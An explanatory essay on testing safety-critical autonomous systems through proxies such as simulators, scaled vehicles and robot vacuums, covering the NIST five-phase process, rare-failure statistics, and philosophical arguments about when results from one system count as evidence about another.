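# Testing safety-critical autonomous systems through proxy systems

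## Why can some autonomous systems not be tested directly, and what can stand in for them?

Proxy testing means running tests on one system and applying the results to another, called the target system. Engineers use it when the target system is too dangerous or too expensive to test in the conditions that matter, or when they cannot create those conditions. Laplante, Kassab and Defranco (2022), in *Proxy Verification and Validation For Critical Autonomous and AI Systems*, gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. It finds its way across a room and steers round chair legs, a little like a self-driving car moving among lorries and pedestrians. If the two machines are similar enough in how they operate and how they were built, the vacuum could act as a proxy system for some aspects of the car. Testing the vacuum would be safer, because a mistake that would kill someone on the road might only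 scuff a skirting board.

A robot vacuum cleaner can stand in for a self-driving car only in the aspects they share. Both might use software that plans a path and avoids obstacles, but tests on the vacuum cleaner can't show how the car brakes on a wet road or responds when a cyclist wobbles. Even for path planning and obstacle avoidance, someone has to show that the two systems share the software and that a failure in one would also be a failure in the other.

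*Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems* (Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-phase process, developed for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for testing critical AI systems (CAIS) through proxies. CAIS contain critical software and can cause substantial harm to the public if they fail. A scenario is one specified test situation, such as a road layout, the weather and the movements of other road users. Testers may be unable to run a given scenario on a CAIS because the test could seriously harm them or the public, because the conditions are extremely difficult or impossible to arrange, or because the scenario is so unlikely that testing it is prohibitively expensive.

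In the 2022 paper, Laplante and colleagues pointed to nuclear power plants, which nobody can test under a real critical temperature overload, and to space systems, which do not run in all their operating modes until after launch. The overload test is too dangerous, and no laboratory can reproduce months of weightlessness, vacuum and radiation together. AI adds to the difficulty because engineers may find its algorithms very hard to verify under any conditions.

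Verification and validation, the terms in both titles, mean different things in systems engineering, and a proxy can supply evidence for either. Verifying a system means checking that the product of a development phase meets the conditions its developers set at the start of that phase. Validating it means checking, during or at the end of development, that it satisfies its specified requirements. For a car's emergency braking, an engineer verifies that the finished code applies the brakes at the distance given in the design document, and validates that the car running this code stops for a child, if the requirements demand it.

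### The arithmetic of rare failures

Cost seems a much stronger reason not to test a system directly when the failures are rare. Otherwise, it seems the weakest of the three reasons, since a rich company can pay for a lot of testing.

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in each of n independent trials, and that all n trials pass. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out any p that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest p still standing therefore solves

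(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After ten rocket flights without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. The rule gives 30% because its approximation is less accurate when the failure rate is not small.

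For a car, each mile can count as a trial, so n is the number of miles driven. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show that a car does better, a developer needs 3/n to fall below 1/100,000,000, which takes about 300 million miles without a death. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, likewise puts the requirement at hundreds of millions of kilometres. If one death occurs during testing, the tester must allow for runs with one death as well as runs with none, so the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the developer needs about 474 million miles.

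Waymo, the robotaxi operator that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven the first of those distances. It had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October 2026, according to Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026). Its detailed public figures stop at the end of June, when it counted 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Over that distance, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, which is about three crashes against an expected 58, going by the company's percentages. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million earlier miles, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. This is strong evidence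 that the cars have so far been safer than people.

Waymo's figures still do not provide the demonstration that the rule of three calls for. Their most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries, and Clubic notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to isolate fatal crashes. *Data*, an article on the news site Tucson.com, describes a fatal crash from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit the rider and drove off. Few people would blame the Waymo car, but the human death rate includes crashes of that kind, so a fair comparison has to count them for Waymo too.

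The rule also requires the probability p to stay constant, which driving more miles cannot ensure. Every software update produces, strictly speaking, a different system with a different p, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note that software changes can require renewed evidence. Waymo's fleet of more than 4,000 cars adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so it would need a year and a half to drive a fresh 300 million miles with the software frozen. No developer would agree to that, and it would be unwise because the updates include safety fixes. In practice, anyone who cites the accumulated record as evidence for today's car is treating the older versions as proxies for the current one. The miles are also not quite independent trials, because if one car misreads a flooded street, others running the same software may well misread it on the same afternoon.

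### What can stand in for the target

The proxy researchers write about most is the simulator, a program that computes the road, the traffic, the sensor readings and the vehicle's motion. It can run rare and hazardous situations repeatedly and in parallel without hurting anyone. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on robot testing and finds 43 that deal mainly with simulated test environments and 13 that deal with real ones. It also lists things that are hard to simulate, including friction, material deformation and sensor noise. The difference between what happens in a simulation and in the corresponding real test is called the reality gap.

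A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular physical system or place, such as one vehicle or one junction. Developers use the term loosely, and their twins differ in what information passes between the original and the copy, and in which direction.

Scaled-down vehicles avoid some of the problems of simulators. DonkeyCar and F1TENTH are small cars with real sensors, computers and motors, at a fraction of the size and price of a full-size vehicle, so glare and wheel slip affect them without having to be simulated. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that running a test on physical hardware does not by itself show that the result carries over to a full-size vehicle. Another kind of stand-in is a less critical product designed for a different job, such as the robot vacuum. In the NIST process, it need not come from the same field as the target. An earlier version of the target has the advantage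 of an operating record, but it lacks the changes that need testing.

Many test rigs mix real parts with computed ones. Engineers name the common mixtures after whatever they put "in the loop", meaning the cycle in which a system senses, acts, and then senses the consequences of its own action. (A system that merely processes a recording is outside the loop, because nothing it does can change what comes next.)

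| Configuration | What is real | What is computed |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing; even the driving logic is a model | Driving logic and surroundings |
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | The surroundings |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Physical hardware, such as the car's electronic control unit | The inputs or surroundings |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A physical vehicle | Some or all of the surroundings |

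These labels are imprecise. A car on an open track with virtual pedestrians fed to its sensors and a car on rollers in front of a projected street could both pass for vehicle-in-the-loop, though only the first has its tyres on a road. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore describe a test set-up by six components, each of which can be real or simulated: the scenario (here only the road and the environmental conditions), the other road users, perception, localization (the vehicle's estimate of where it is), actuation (steering, brakes, throttle and the resulting motion), and the control unit with its driving software. This describes a set-up much better than a single label does, and a reader of a test report could reasonably ask for it.

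A test can replace the system, its surroundings, or both. Testing a robot vacuum in a living room replaces both the car and the street. On a closed course, engineers keep the real car and replace only the traffic, using vehicles and dummies that follow a plan. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) ranks test surroundings by how much testers can control them, with simulators first, closed courses in the middle and public roads last. More control makes it easier to test rare situations but makes the tests less realistic.

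A developer who tests the real car on a closed course has to show that the staged traffic resembles real traffic in the ways that matter for the test. If another machine replaces the car, the developer has to show that it would decide and move as the car does, and usually that the test environment is also a fair substitute. Laplante and colleagues compare the NIST process with transfer learning, in which engineers take a model trained on data from one environment and use it in another, but they note that in proxy testing both the model and the environment may differ.

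A proxy system also differs from a proxy measure. Someone who counts near-misses instead of crashes has changed what the test measures but may still be testing the real car on a real road. Li and colleagues stress the difference between a violation that testers observe and a risk that they infer from such a metric. Waymo also uses proxy measures. Deaths are too few to compare, so the company reports more common outcomes such as airbag deployments and injuries, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers. Injury crashes are frequent enough to give a fairly tight estimate, but inferring proportionally fewer deaths from them is a separate step, which even a highly faithful simulator would not support.

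### What a wrong proxy costs

A proxy can mislead engineers in two ways. It can give false confidence by passing a scenario that the target would fail, perhaps because simulated conditions are easier than real ones. It can also raise a false alarm by failing a scenario that the target would pass. False alarms waste time on defects that exist only in the simulator, while false confidence leaves a real defect in a system that people are about to trust. To find out which error has occurred, engineers need a paired test, which runs the same scenario on both proxy and target. When researchers have run such tests, sometimes only some of the failures have carried over. Engineers cannot run a paired test for the reactor in temperature overload, because they cannot run that scenario on the real reactor.

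Some similar errors are not caused by the proxy. Li and colleagues describe tests that a car fails unfairly, because another vehicle cuts in so close that no car with those brakes could have stopped. They also describe tests that are too easy to pass. If a car reaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive straight through, it passes, but the result doesn't show whether it was driving well or would have got through anyway. Greater fidelity, meaning a more accurate reproduction of the target's properties, would fix neither problem, because both come from the choice of scenario or the criterion for a pass. A test of the real car would have the same problems.

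The harm from false confidence and false alarms depends on how engineers use the proxy's result. The least demanding use is to search for scenarios worth testing on the target. Engineers might simulate 100,000 versions of a cut-in, then stage the worst twenty on a closed course. Since they test the target itself before drawing a conclusion, a false alarm wastes a morning at the track. False confidence does more harm, because the search discards a scenario that the engineers wanted to find.

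A car that passes the hardest tests may still fail milder ones, so the ordinary cases need testing too. Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if passing a harder test implies passing easier ones, and determinate if passing a manoeuvre from one state implies passing it from every state along the way. They tested eight open autopilots and found that most lacked these properties.

Engineers can also use a proxy to make an estimate from tests on the target more precise. The proxy can be wrong as long as its error is consistent. Suppose that simulated stopping distances are always two metres too short. A few dozen tests run both in simulation and on the target would reveal the offset, and the engineers could then correct thousands of simulated results by adding two metres. The proxy's results need only rise and fall with the target's, not match them. If they don't, the engineers have wasted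 their simulator time but still have the results of their real tests.

Both of these uses assume that somebody can run at least a few tests on the target. That is usually true when a test is merely expensive. When a test is lethal or impossible, testers must rely on the proxy alone. Laplante and colleagues at NIST have something close to this in mind, since they define the proxy's job as covering the features of the CAIS that testers cannot test directly. They concede that the coverage will probably be incomplete, but argue that proxy testing is still worth doing. They may be right, but there is then no test of the target to reveal false confidence in the proxy's results. Testers have only an argument that the two systems are alike in the respects that matter, under conditions in which nobody has ever watched the target run.

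## When does a result from one system count as evidence about another?

Any argument that a proxy and its target are alike in the respects that matter is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such arguments. For a proxy test it comes to this:

1. The proxy is like the target in certain known respects.
2. In a test, the proxy behaved in a certain way.
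3. Therefore the target will behave in the same way, or in a similar one.

The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. A robot vacuum steers around obstacles, as a self-driving car does, and may have gone ten years without injuring anyone, but that doesn't show that the car is harmless. In *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016), the philosopher Karim Thébault calls an experiment internally valid if the experimenters learn about the system they are testing, and externally valid if what they learn bears on the systems they care about. Good laboratory practice secures internal validity, but even a flawless test of the vacuum wouldn't show that the results bear on the car.

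Finding more similarities between two systems does little to make a result from one count as evidence about the other. The encyclopedia repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who noticed that "has the same colour as", among swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

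Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, held that a result from one system counts as evidence about another only if the features they share are causes of the behaviour in question and the systems do not differ in anything essential to how those causes work. Which differences are essential depends on the inference. For example, a car's mass greatly affects its braking distance but has no effect on whether its software can find a route round a parked van.

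The most similar proxy isn't always the most informative, because causes can hinder an effect as well as promote it. The encyclopedia's example is the search for life on Mars. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which resemble Mars today more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But the microbes are better evidence of life on ancient Mars, because cold hinders life. Similarly, if a proxy gets through a foggy scenario with a poor camera, that is stronger evidence that a target with a good camera would get through than if the proxy had used the target's camera, provided that the better camera brings no problems of its own.

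An analogy sometimes yields a correct prediction even when no one knows what causes the predicted property to accompany the shared ones. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and suggested that lightning, like the fluid, would be attracted by metal points. He had no theory connecting the twelve properties to this attraction, but he proposed to test it: "Let the experiment be made". Engineers who use a proxy often can't run the experiment on the system they care about, so they need to know the causes that connect the shared properties to the predicted one.

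### Obstacle avoidance in a vacuum and a car

*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) separates three levels at which two populations can differ: the values a variable takes, the strength of its influence, and the structure of the mechanism. The paper is about economic policy, but the levels also apply well to machines.

Suppose that a vacuum and a car run the same obstacle-avoidance software, which takes half a second to react. A machine moving at speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, needs a stopping distance of

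d = v·t + v²/(2a).

The figures below are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements of any product.

| | Vacuum | Car on a dry road |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.3 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Braking deceleration | 1 m/s² | 7 m/s² |
| Stopping distance | 0.2 m | 79 m |
| Time needed to stop | 0.8 s | 4.8 s |
| Sensor range | 4 m | 150 m |
| Sensor range divided by stopping distance | 20 | 1.9 |

The car is 100 times as fast as the vacuum but needs about 400 times the distance to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Its sensors have a longer range, but not by enough to make up for this. If dirt on the sensors halves their range, the vacuum still detects an obstacle ten stopping distances away and stops in time. The car detects one at 75 metres, needs 79 to stop, and hits it. On a wet road, where the deceleration might fall to 4 m/s², the car needs about 128 metres.

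Suppose the shared software has a defect that adds another half second to its reactions. The vacuum rolls 15 centimetres further and the car 15 metres. Both machines have the defect, but a tester who counts collisions will find it only in the car. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) describes the philosopher Daniel Steel's account of extrapolation, in which a disrupting factor is one that cancels a cause's usual effect. The vacuum's generous margin is a disrupting factor because it stops a slow reaction from causing a crash. Assuming both machines use the same processor, the tester could avoid this problem by timing the vacuum's decisions instead of counting its collisions, because the delay arises in the software, before the margin has any effect.

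Moving obstacles make the car's problem different in structure from the vacuum's. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.2 metres while the vacuum stops, and about 7 metres, or two traffic lanes, while the car does. The car therefore has to predict where people will be, which the vacuum hardly needs to do. People also respond to the car by waiting, waving it on or running, while chair legs don't respond to the vacuum.

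A difference between the two systems can even reverse a result. A robot vacuum that stops whenever it is unsure will pass nearly every safety test, because a stationary vacuum is safe almost anywhere. A car that followed the same rule could stop in the fast lane of a motorway and be hit from behind, so a feature that improved the vacuum's score would make the car more dangerous.

The vacuum can still serve as a proxy for parts of the software that don't depend on speed, such as the geometry of route planning. If the planner sends the vacuum into a gap narrower than its body, and the car runs the same code with different dimensions, the developers have good reason to check the car for the same mistake. A list of shared features, such as the table engineers draw up in the NIST process, supports conclusions only about behaviour those features produce.

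### The extrapolator's circle

That comparison relied on facts about the car, including its braking, its sensor range and the traffic around it. But a proxy is worth using only when testers can't learn enough from the target itself. To know that the proxy is similar enough, they seem to need the knowledge of the target that the proxy was meant to supply. Steel named this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

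Khosrowi explains the problem using a causal chain. Suppose an experiment in one population shows that X causes Y through Z. To apply the result to a second population, researchers want to confirm that the same chain operates there. But if they confirm that X causes Z and Z causes Y in the second population, they already know that X causes Y there and didn't need the original experiment.

Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, objects to the proposal to assume that results carry over unless there is a known reason why they should not. This assumption makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least, since someone who has never looked for differences will not have found any. Under this rule, a team could justify using a proxy without having studied how it differs from the real system.

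Steel replies that researchers don't have to compare the whole causal chain. In his method, comparative process tracing, they first work out the mechanism in the proxy, then compare it with the target's only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. A bottleneck, a late stage through which every influence must pass, is especially useful to compare. If a change at the start of the chain still produces its usual effect at the bottleneck in the target, then any differences at the stages in between have not blocked that effect.

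His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats but had not been found to do so in mice, and nobody could ethically feed it to people to see which animal they resembled. People exposed to aflatoxin did have more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the disease too. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The processed poison also bound to DNA in rat liver cells and caused a particular mutation, which appeared in human cells in a dish too. Researchers could therefore tell that the rat was the better model without tracing the whole path to cancer in a living person.

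Khosrowi doubts that the method applies as widely as Steel hopes. With aflatoxin, researchers had already observed both the exposure and the cancer in humans, and wanted to know whether the exposure had caused the cancer. It is harder to predict the effect of something that has never happened in the target. Khosrowi's example is a region where nobody has handed out mosquito nets. Statistics from that region cannot show whether people would hang the nets over their beds or fish with them. Researchers can ask people what they would do, though the answers may be unreliable. They can also catch local mosquitoes and check that the insecticide kills them, which tests one link of the causal chain without distributing any nets.

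Most proxy tests of safety-critical machines are predictions of this harder kind, but engineers have an advantage over economists because they can test parts of the target separately. To brake for a child, a car must detect the child, decide to brake, and apply the brakes. Engineers can test the real sensors on a child-sized dummy and send the real brakes an emergency command on a wet, empty track. Both tests involve the target, and neither endangers a child. The proxy is then needed only for what these tests leave out, such as what the software decides to do when a child darts out from behind a bus.

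The method works for machines when the mechanism divides into known stages, engineers can run the doubtful stages under the relevant conditions, and the stages behave the same separately as together. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has few stages to compare. An overheating reactor may damage its sensors, pumps and wiring at the same time, so parts that pass separate tests may fail together. Deployment can also change the mechanism. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed two rice harvests a year. The project made the villagers better off at first, but the rush between harvests led landowners to replace hired labourers with machines. Similarly, pedestrians who learn that robotaxis always stop may start stepping out in front of them, which no test before the launch would have included.

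Even where it works, comparative process tracing can show only that a cause operates in the target, not how strongly. That may be enough to justify banning a carcinogen, but engineers testing a car already know that braking shortens the distance travelled. They need to know whether it shortens it to 79 metres or 128. To carry over a quantity, they need a bound on how far the two systems' behaviour can differ, and a margin at least that large.

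Researchers can also sometimes apply a result from one system to another without comparing their mechanisms. Russo points out that doctors do this when they apply the results of randomised drug trials to the wider population. Similarly, a manufacturer can crash one car to learn about others of the same model, because the crashed car is a sample from a production line that makes the cars alike. This reasoning doesn't extend results from a robot vacuum to cars, because the vacuum isn't a sample from a population that includes cars.

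### Targets that nobody can reach

Physicists cannot take a black hole apart to study it. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should emit faint heat radiation. For a typical black hole, this radiation would be millions of times colder than the background radiation that fills the sky, so no instrument can detect it. In 1981 William Unruh proposed a proxy, a fluid that at some point flows faster than sound travels in it. Sound cannot escape upstream past that point, much as light cannot escape from a black hole, so physicists call such systems "dumb holes", meaning mute. The equation for small sound waves in a suitable fluid has the same form as the equation for a field near a black hole, with the speed of sound replacing the speed of light. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the sonic equivalent of Hawking's radiation in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a cloud of atoms close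 to absolute zero.

Philosophers disagree about whether his experiment is evidence about black holes. In *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017) argue that such experiments can confirm a claim about a target that nobody can observe. They require an adequate model of each system, a precise mathematical match between the two models, and evidence from outside the models that the match is no accident. For dumb holes, this outside evidence comes from universality, meaning that the effect does not depend on what the system is made of. Theoretical calculations would support universality, as would finding the effect in several different media. Dardashti and colleagues did not claim that anyone had yet met these conditions.

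Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that the argument begs the question. It assumes that Hawking's model describes real black holes adequately, and that model already implies that they radiate. On their view, a dumb hole can confirm that anything the model accurately describes will radiate, but not that the model accurately describes black holes.

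*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), by Dardashti and colleagues with Stephan Hartmann, also makes a probabilistic case for confirmation. It proves that seeing the effect in the laboratory raises the probability that the black-hole model is adequate, if both models depend on a common claim of universality. The proof assumes some initial chance that universality covers black holes as well as fluids, which is close to what the critics want established.

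However, Crowther and colleagues' objection may also rule out good evidence. Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, point out that when Galileo inferred mountains on the Moon from its shadows, he assumed that light travels there as it does on Earth. Nobody had confirmed this, but his observations were still good evidence. They also criticize the universality argument, because nobody knows whether the conditions behind the calculations hold for black holes. They would give dumb holes a limited role based on Hesse's criteria. Hawking's calculation relies on known physics at energies where that physics probably breaks down, and the calculation for fluids has a similar problem at the scale of atoms. If the sonic effect occurs despite this problem, that is some reason to think that the gravitational one might too.

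This seems the most reasonable position, and the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Both accept that the evidence is only as good as the reasons for thinking that the model fits the target. Engineers usually have better reasons than astrophysicists do. They built the reactor, have watched it run at normal temperatures and can heat samples of its materials in a furnace. But Crowther and colleagues' objection does apply to simulators in one important way. If a simulator computes tyre grip from a formula, a million simulated stops cannot show that real tyres obey the formula. Crowther and colleagues also allow that dumb holes could become ordinary experiments on black holes if physicists could one day check the model on real ones. Paired tests provide this kind of check for a proxy, but only for conditions like those in which the pairs were run.

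### How much a pass or a failure is worth

A physicist may find a result interesting if it gives a hypothesis some support, but a safety engineer needs to know how much support it gives. Suppose the target system would fail 10 of 1,000 scenarios. A fairly good proxy fails 7 of those 10, but also 50 of the other 990.

| | Target would fail | Target would pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy fails | 7 | 50 | 57 |
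| Proxy passes | 3 | 940 | 943 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The target fails 7 of the 57 scenarios that the proxy fails, or 12%. It fails 1% of all scenarios, so a target failure is about twelve times as likely when the proxy fails as in a scenario picked at random. Of the 943 scenarios that the proxy passes, the target fails 3, or 0.32%, so a proxy pass reduces the risk to about a third of the 1% base rate.

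An engineer can follow up the proxy's failures. Testing all 57 on the target exposes the 50 false alarms and finds 7 real defects, which is about eight tests per defect. If the full scenario is too dangerous to run, the proxy's failure still shows which stage went wrong, and the engineer can test that stage of the target alone. A pass doesn't show the engineer where to look. Finding the 3 hidden failures would take up to 943 more tests on the target, or about 314 per defect, and the proxy was supposed to make that testing unnecessary. If the scenarios are impossible to run, nobody can check the passes at all.

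*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats proxy results as biased but informative, and uses them to choose which scenarios to run on the target rather than to replace those runs. Even this approach becomes less efficient as the target improves. If the target failed only 1 scenario in 1,000 and the proxy's error rates stayed the same, about 1.4% of proxy failures would also occur on the target, and the engineer would need about 73 tests to find one.

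Now suppose the target may fail in no more than one encounter in a million, and the 1,000 scenarios are typical encounters. After a proxy pass, the remaining risk is 0.32%, or about 3,200 in a million. Each pass divides the odds of failure by about three, so it would take roughly eight proxies of this quality to reach one in a million, and only if their mistakes were independent. If all eight were simulators that left out black ice, for example, they would all pass a scenario in which black ice causes a fatal crash.

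A single proxy could show that the target is safe only if it missed fewer than about one in 10,000 of the target's failures, and this one misses three in ten. By the rule of three, establishing such a low miss rate with 95% confidence would require the proxy to catch about 32,000 real failures of the target without missing one. A developer with that many recorded failures could judge the system's safety from those records, without a proxy.

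## How does the NIST process choose a proxy?

The NIST process grew out of two conference papers from autumn 2022. In early October, Laplante and colleagues proposed pairing each critical AI system with a non-critical one that has a similar application, operational profile, users and algorithms. Four weeks later, *A Taxonomy of Critical AI System Characteristics for Use in Proxy System Testing* (DeFranco, Kassab and Laplante, 2022) presented five dimensions for describing a system, along with a weighting system for finding equivalent proxies. A related paper at the same conference, *Investigating Bugs in AI-Infused Systems* (Kassab, Defranco and Laplante, 2022), classified the defects that critical AI systems are likely to have, so that engineers could build proxies with similar defects.

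In September 2024, Laplante and colleagues turned the pairing idea and the five dimensions into a process with five phases, which NIST published as a cybersecurity white paper:

1. Assess the risk of the critical system.
2. Find or build proxies that match it on the five dimensions.
3. Test whether the proxies really are similar to it.
4. Write misuse cases for each proxy, meaning descriptions of how it could go wrong.
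5. Run the misuse cases on the proxies.

The process is meant to supplement an organisation's other testing, not replace it. The white paper is only twelve pages long, with about four pages on Phase 2 and a single sentence on Phase 5.

### Describing the target and its candidates

Phase 1 mostly determines whether a system counts as critical. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists 16 sectors, among them dams, nuclear reactors and financial services, whose destruction would debilitate the country. A system in any of these sectors could count as critical. This criterion is too broad on its own, since the sectors also include hotels, shops and gaming. Laplante and colleagues suggest that each sector could narrow it by considering how much the AI does. In healthcare, for instance, AI may assist a doctor, augment the doctor's work or act autonomously, and they would class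 an autonomous system as a CAIS.

In Phase 2, engineers describe the target and each candidate proxy on the five dimensions. The physical environment can be natural (such as a forest or lake), built (such as a factory or school), or cyberspace. The purpose covers what the system is for and what kind of AI task it performs, such as planning or computer vision. It also covers autonomy, because the proxy must be the same type of autonomous system as the target. For example, many cars steer themselves but rely on a driver to take over when something goes wrong. A robot vacuum can't be used to test whether the driver would take over in time, because it has nobody to hand over to.

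Operational characteristics describe how the system behaves and the consequences of its failure, using five codes, O1 to O5. The algorithms and the type of learning should also match. Learning may be supervised (from labelled examples) or unsupervised (from patterns in unlabelled data). The fifth dimension, development techniques, includes the programming language and how the team writes its software.

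Laplante and colleagues include a shared programming language as a relevant similarity between a proxy and the real system because development techniques can have side effects that affect safety. For example, an ordinary Java program occasionally pauses to reclaim unused memory. If a vacuum and a car both ran on Java, these pauses might sometimes make both react late, and an engineer could discover the problem by timing the vacuum's decisions, without a road test.

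Users were on the October 2022 list of things to match, but they are not one of the five dimensions, which seems a loss. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), which uses the robot vacuum as its simple case, points out that the people who deal with such a robot know it is there and can cope with it. A driverless car also meets people who haven't noticed it, such as a cyclist looking at a phone. Tests in a living room with people used to the vacuum would miss this difference.

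### The entries for the car and the vacuum

In the white paper's worked example, the target is an autonomous vehicle, and the aim is to test its obstacle-avoidance algorithm. The proxies are a robot vacuum and a robot weed killer. All three machines have the same entries for environment ("land"), purpose ("reasoning, learning, planning, services"), algorithm ("KMP") and programming language (Java).

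The table below shows the operational codes that Laplante and colleagues give to the car and the vacuum. The last two columns contain illustrative entries that would be easier to defend. The five digits in O2 stand for navigating, acquiring a target, attacking it, gathering something and delivering something, with a 1 for each that applies. O3 to O5 run from 0 (no consequences) to 9 (catastrophic).

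| Code | Car, as published | Vacuum, as published | Car, more plausibly | Vacuum, more plausibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1: does it move? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| O2: mission | 11111 | 11111 | 10001 | 10010 |
| O3: financial consequences | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| O4: social consequences | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| O5: human risk | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Several published entries are hard to believe. According to O2, both the car and the vacuum attack targets. According to O3, the failure of a self-driving car has no financial consequences. According to O5, the failure of a robot vacuum is as dangerous to people as the failure of a car, although the vacuum is in the example because it is supposed to be harmless. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes such robots as having little scope for autonomous action and no complex interactions with their surroundings. The vacuum's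 row is identical to the weed killer's, for which a high human risk makes more sense, so the vacuum's 9 for human risk may be a copying error.

The only published difference between the car and the vacuum is in social consequences, and it looks exaggerated. This code includes privacy, on which the vacuum scores 0. But a robot that maps people's homes can threaten their privacy, and *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* mentions experts who compared four premium robot vacuums on privacy and security.

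If we count the five codes separately, each machine has nine entries, and the vacuum matches the car on eight. With the more plausible codes, it would match on five. Engineers also can't use the published entries to choose between the vacuum and the weed killer as a proxy, because the two match each other on all nine entries.

Correcting the scores would expose a more serious problem with O3 to O5, which measure the harm a failure would do. Laplante and colleagues say that matching the operational characteristics is vital for a proxy's accuracy, but engineers want a proxy whose failures do little harm. A system that matched the car perfectly on human risk would be as dangerous to test as the car. It would make more sense to match proxies on the other entries and then use O3 to O5 to pick the safest of the good matches.

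The example omits speed, mass, stopping distance and sensor range, all of which affect whether a machine hits an obstacle. The entry "land" covers both a carpet and a motorway, even though the white paper's description of environments would allow a finer distinction. Laplante and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point and expect fields such as aerospace and medicine to develop their own versions. They also admit that the scales are arbitrary and could just as well run from 0 to 99. Engineers could easily add a column for speed, but they would still need to know how a difference in speed changes the result.

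### Matching the algorithm

The algorithm matters most in this example because it is what is being tested. But Laplante and colleagues never explain what "KMP" stands for. To most programmers it means the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which can't steer around obstacles. It searches a text for a word and uses each partial match to avoid rereading characters.

"KMP" could also refer to the method introduced in *Kernelized Movement Primitives* (2017), in which a robot learns a path from human demonstrations and can adapt it to new situations. *EKMP* (2021) extended the method to avoid obstacles. This reading fits the purpose of the example much better, but the white paper cites neither work, and the method would be an odd choice for a vacuum, which needs to cover a floor rather than copy a movement. "KMP" is probably a placeholder for the name of a real algorithm.

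Matching the algorithm by name is not enough if the algorithm learns from data. A vacuum's obstacle detector might have learned from pictures of socks, cables and chair legs, and a car's from pictures of pedestrians and lorries. The two could use the same type of neural network and still make completely different mistakes. Laplante and colleagues say that confidence in the proxy's results depends on how equivalent its training data are to the target's, and that equivalence may sometimes be impossible. It almost certainly is for a vacuum and a car, so the vacuum can be a good proxy only for hand-written software, such as a route planner, or for the general way the system handles a fault.

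The entries also need weights, because some matches matter much more than others. DeFranco and colleagues proposed a weighting system in 2022, but the white paper contains no weights and no formula for combining the entries into a score. Suppose engineers weighted each of the five dimensions at 20%. A proxy that matched the target on everything except the algorithm would score 80%, even though it would be useless for testing the algorithm. If the algorithm had a weight of 60% and the other dimensions 10% each, the same proxy would score 40%.

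Engineers would have to choose new weights for each test. If they were looking for pauses caused by Java's memory management, the programming language would deserve most of the weight and the environment hardly any. But whatever the weights, enough small similarities can outweigh a difference that makes the proxy unsuitable, so it would be safer to require some matches.

### Testing the proxy against the target

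A table of features can only suggest that two systems will behave alike. In Phase 3, engineers check this by running ordinary use cases on the proxies and on the target and comparing the results. Laplante and colleagues arrange the machines in their example as a ladder, in order of increasing criticality and functionality:

robot vacuum → robot weed killer → robot lawn mower → autonomous vehicle

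They justify the ladder by saying that all four machines use similar algorithms for navigation and obstacle avoidance. The tables have no entries for the lawn mower, so its similarity to the other machines is only an assertion. Engineers would compare the vacuum first with the weed killer and then with the car.

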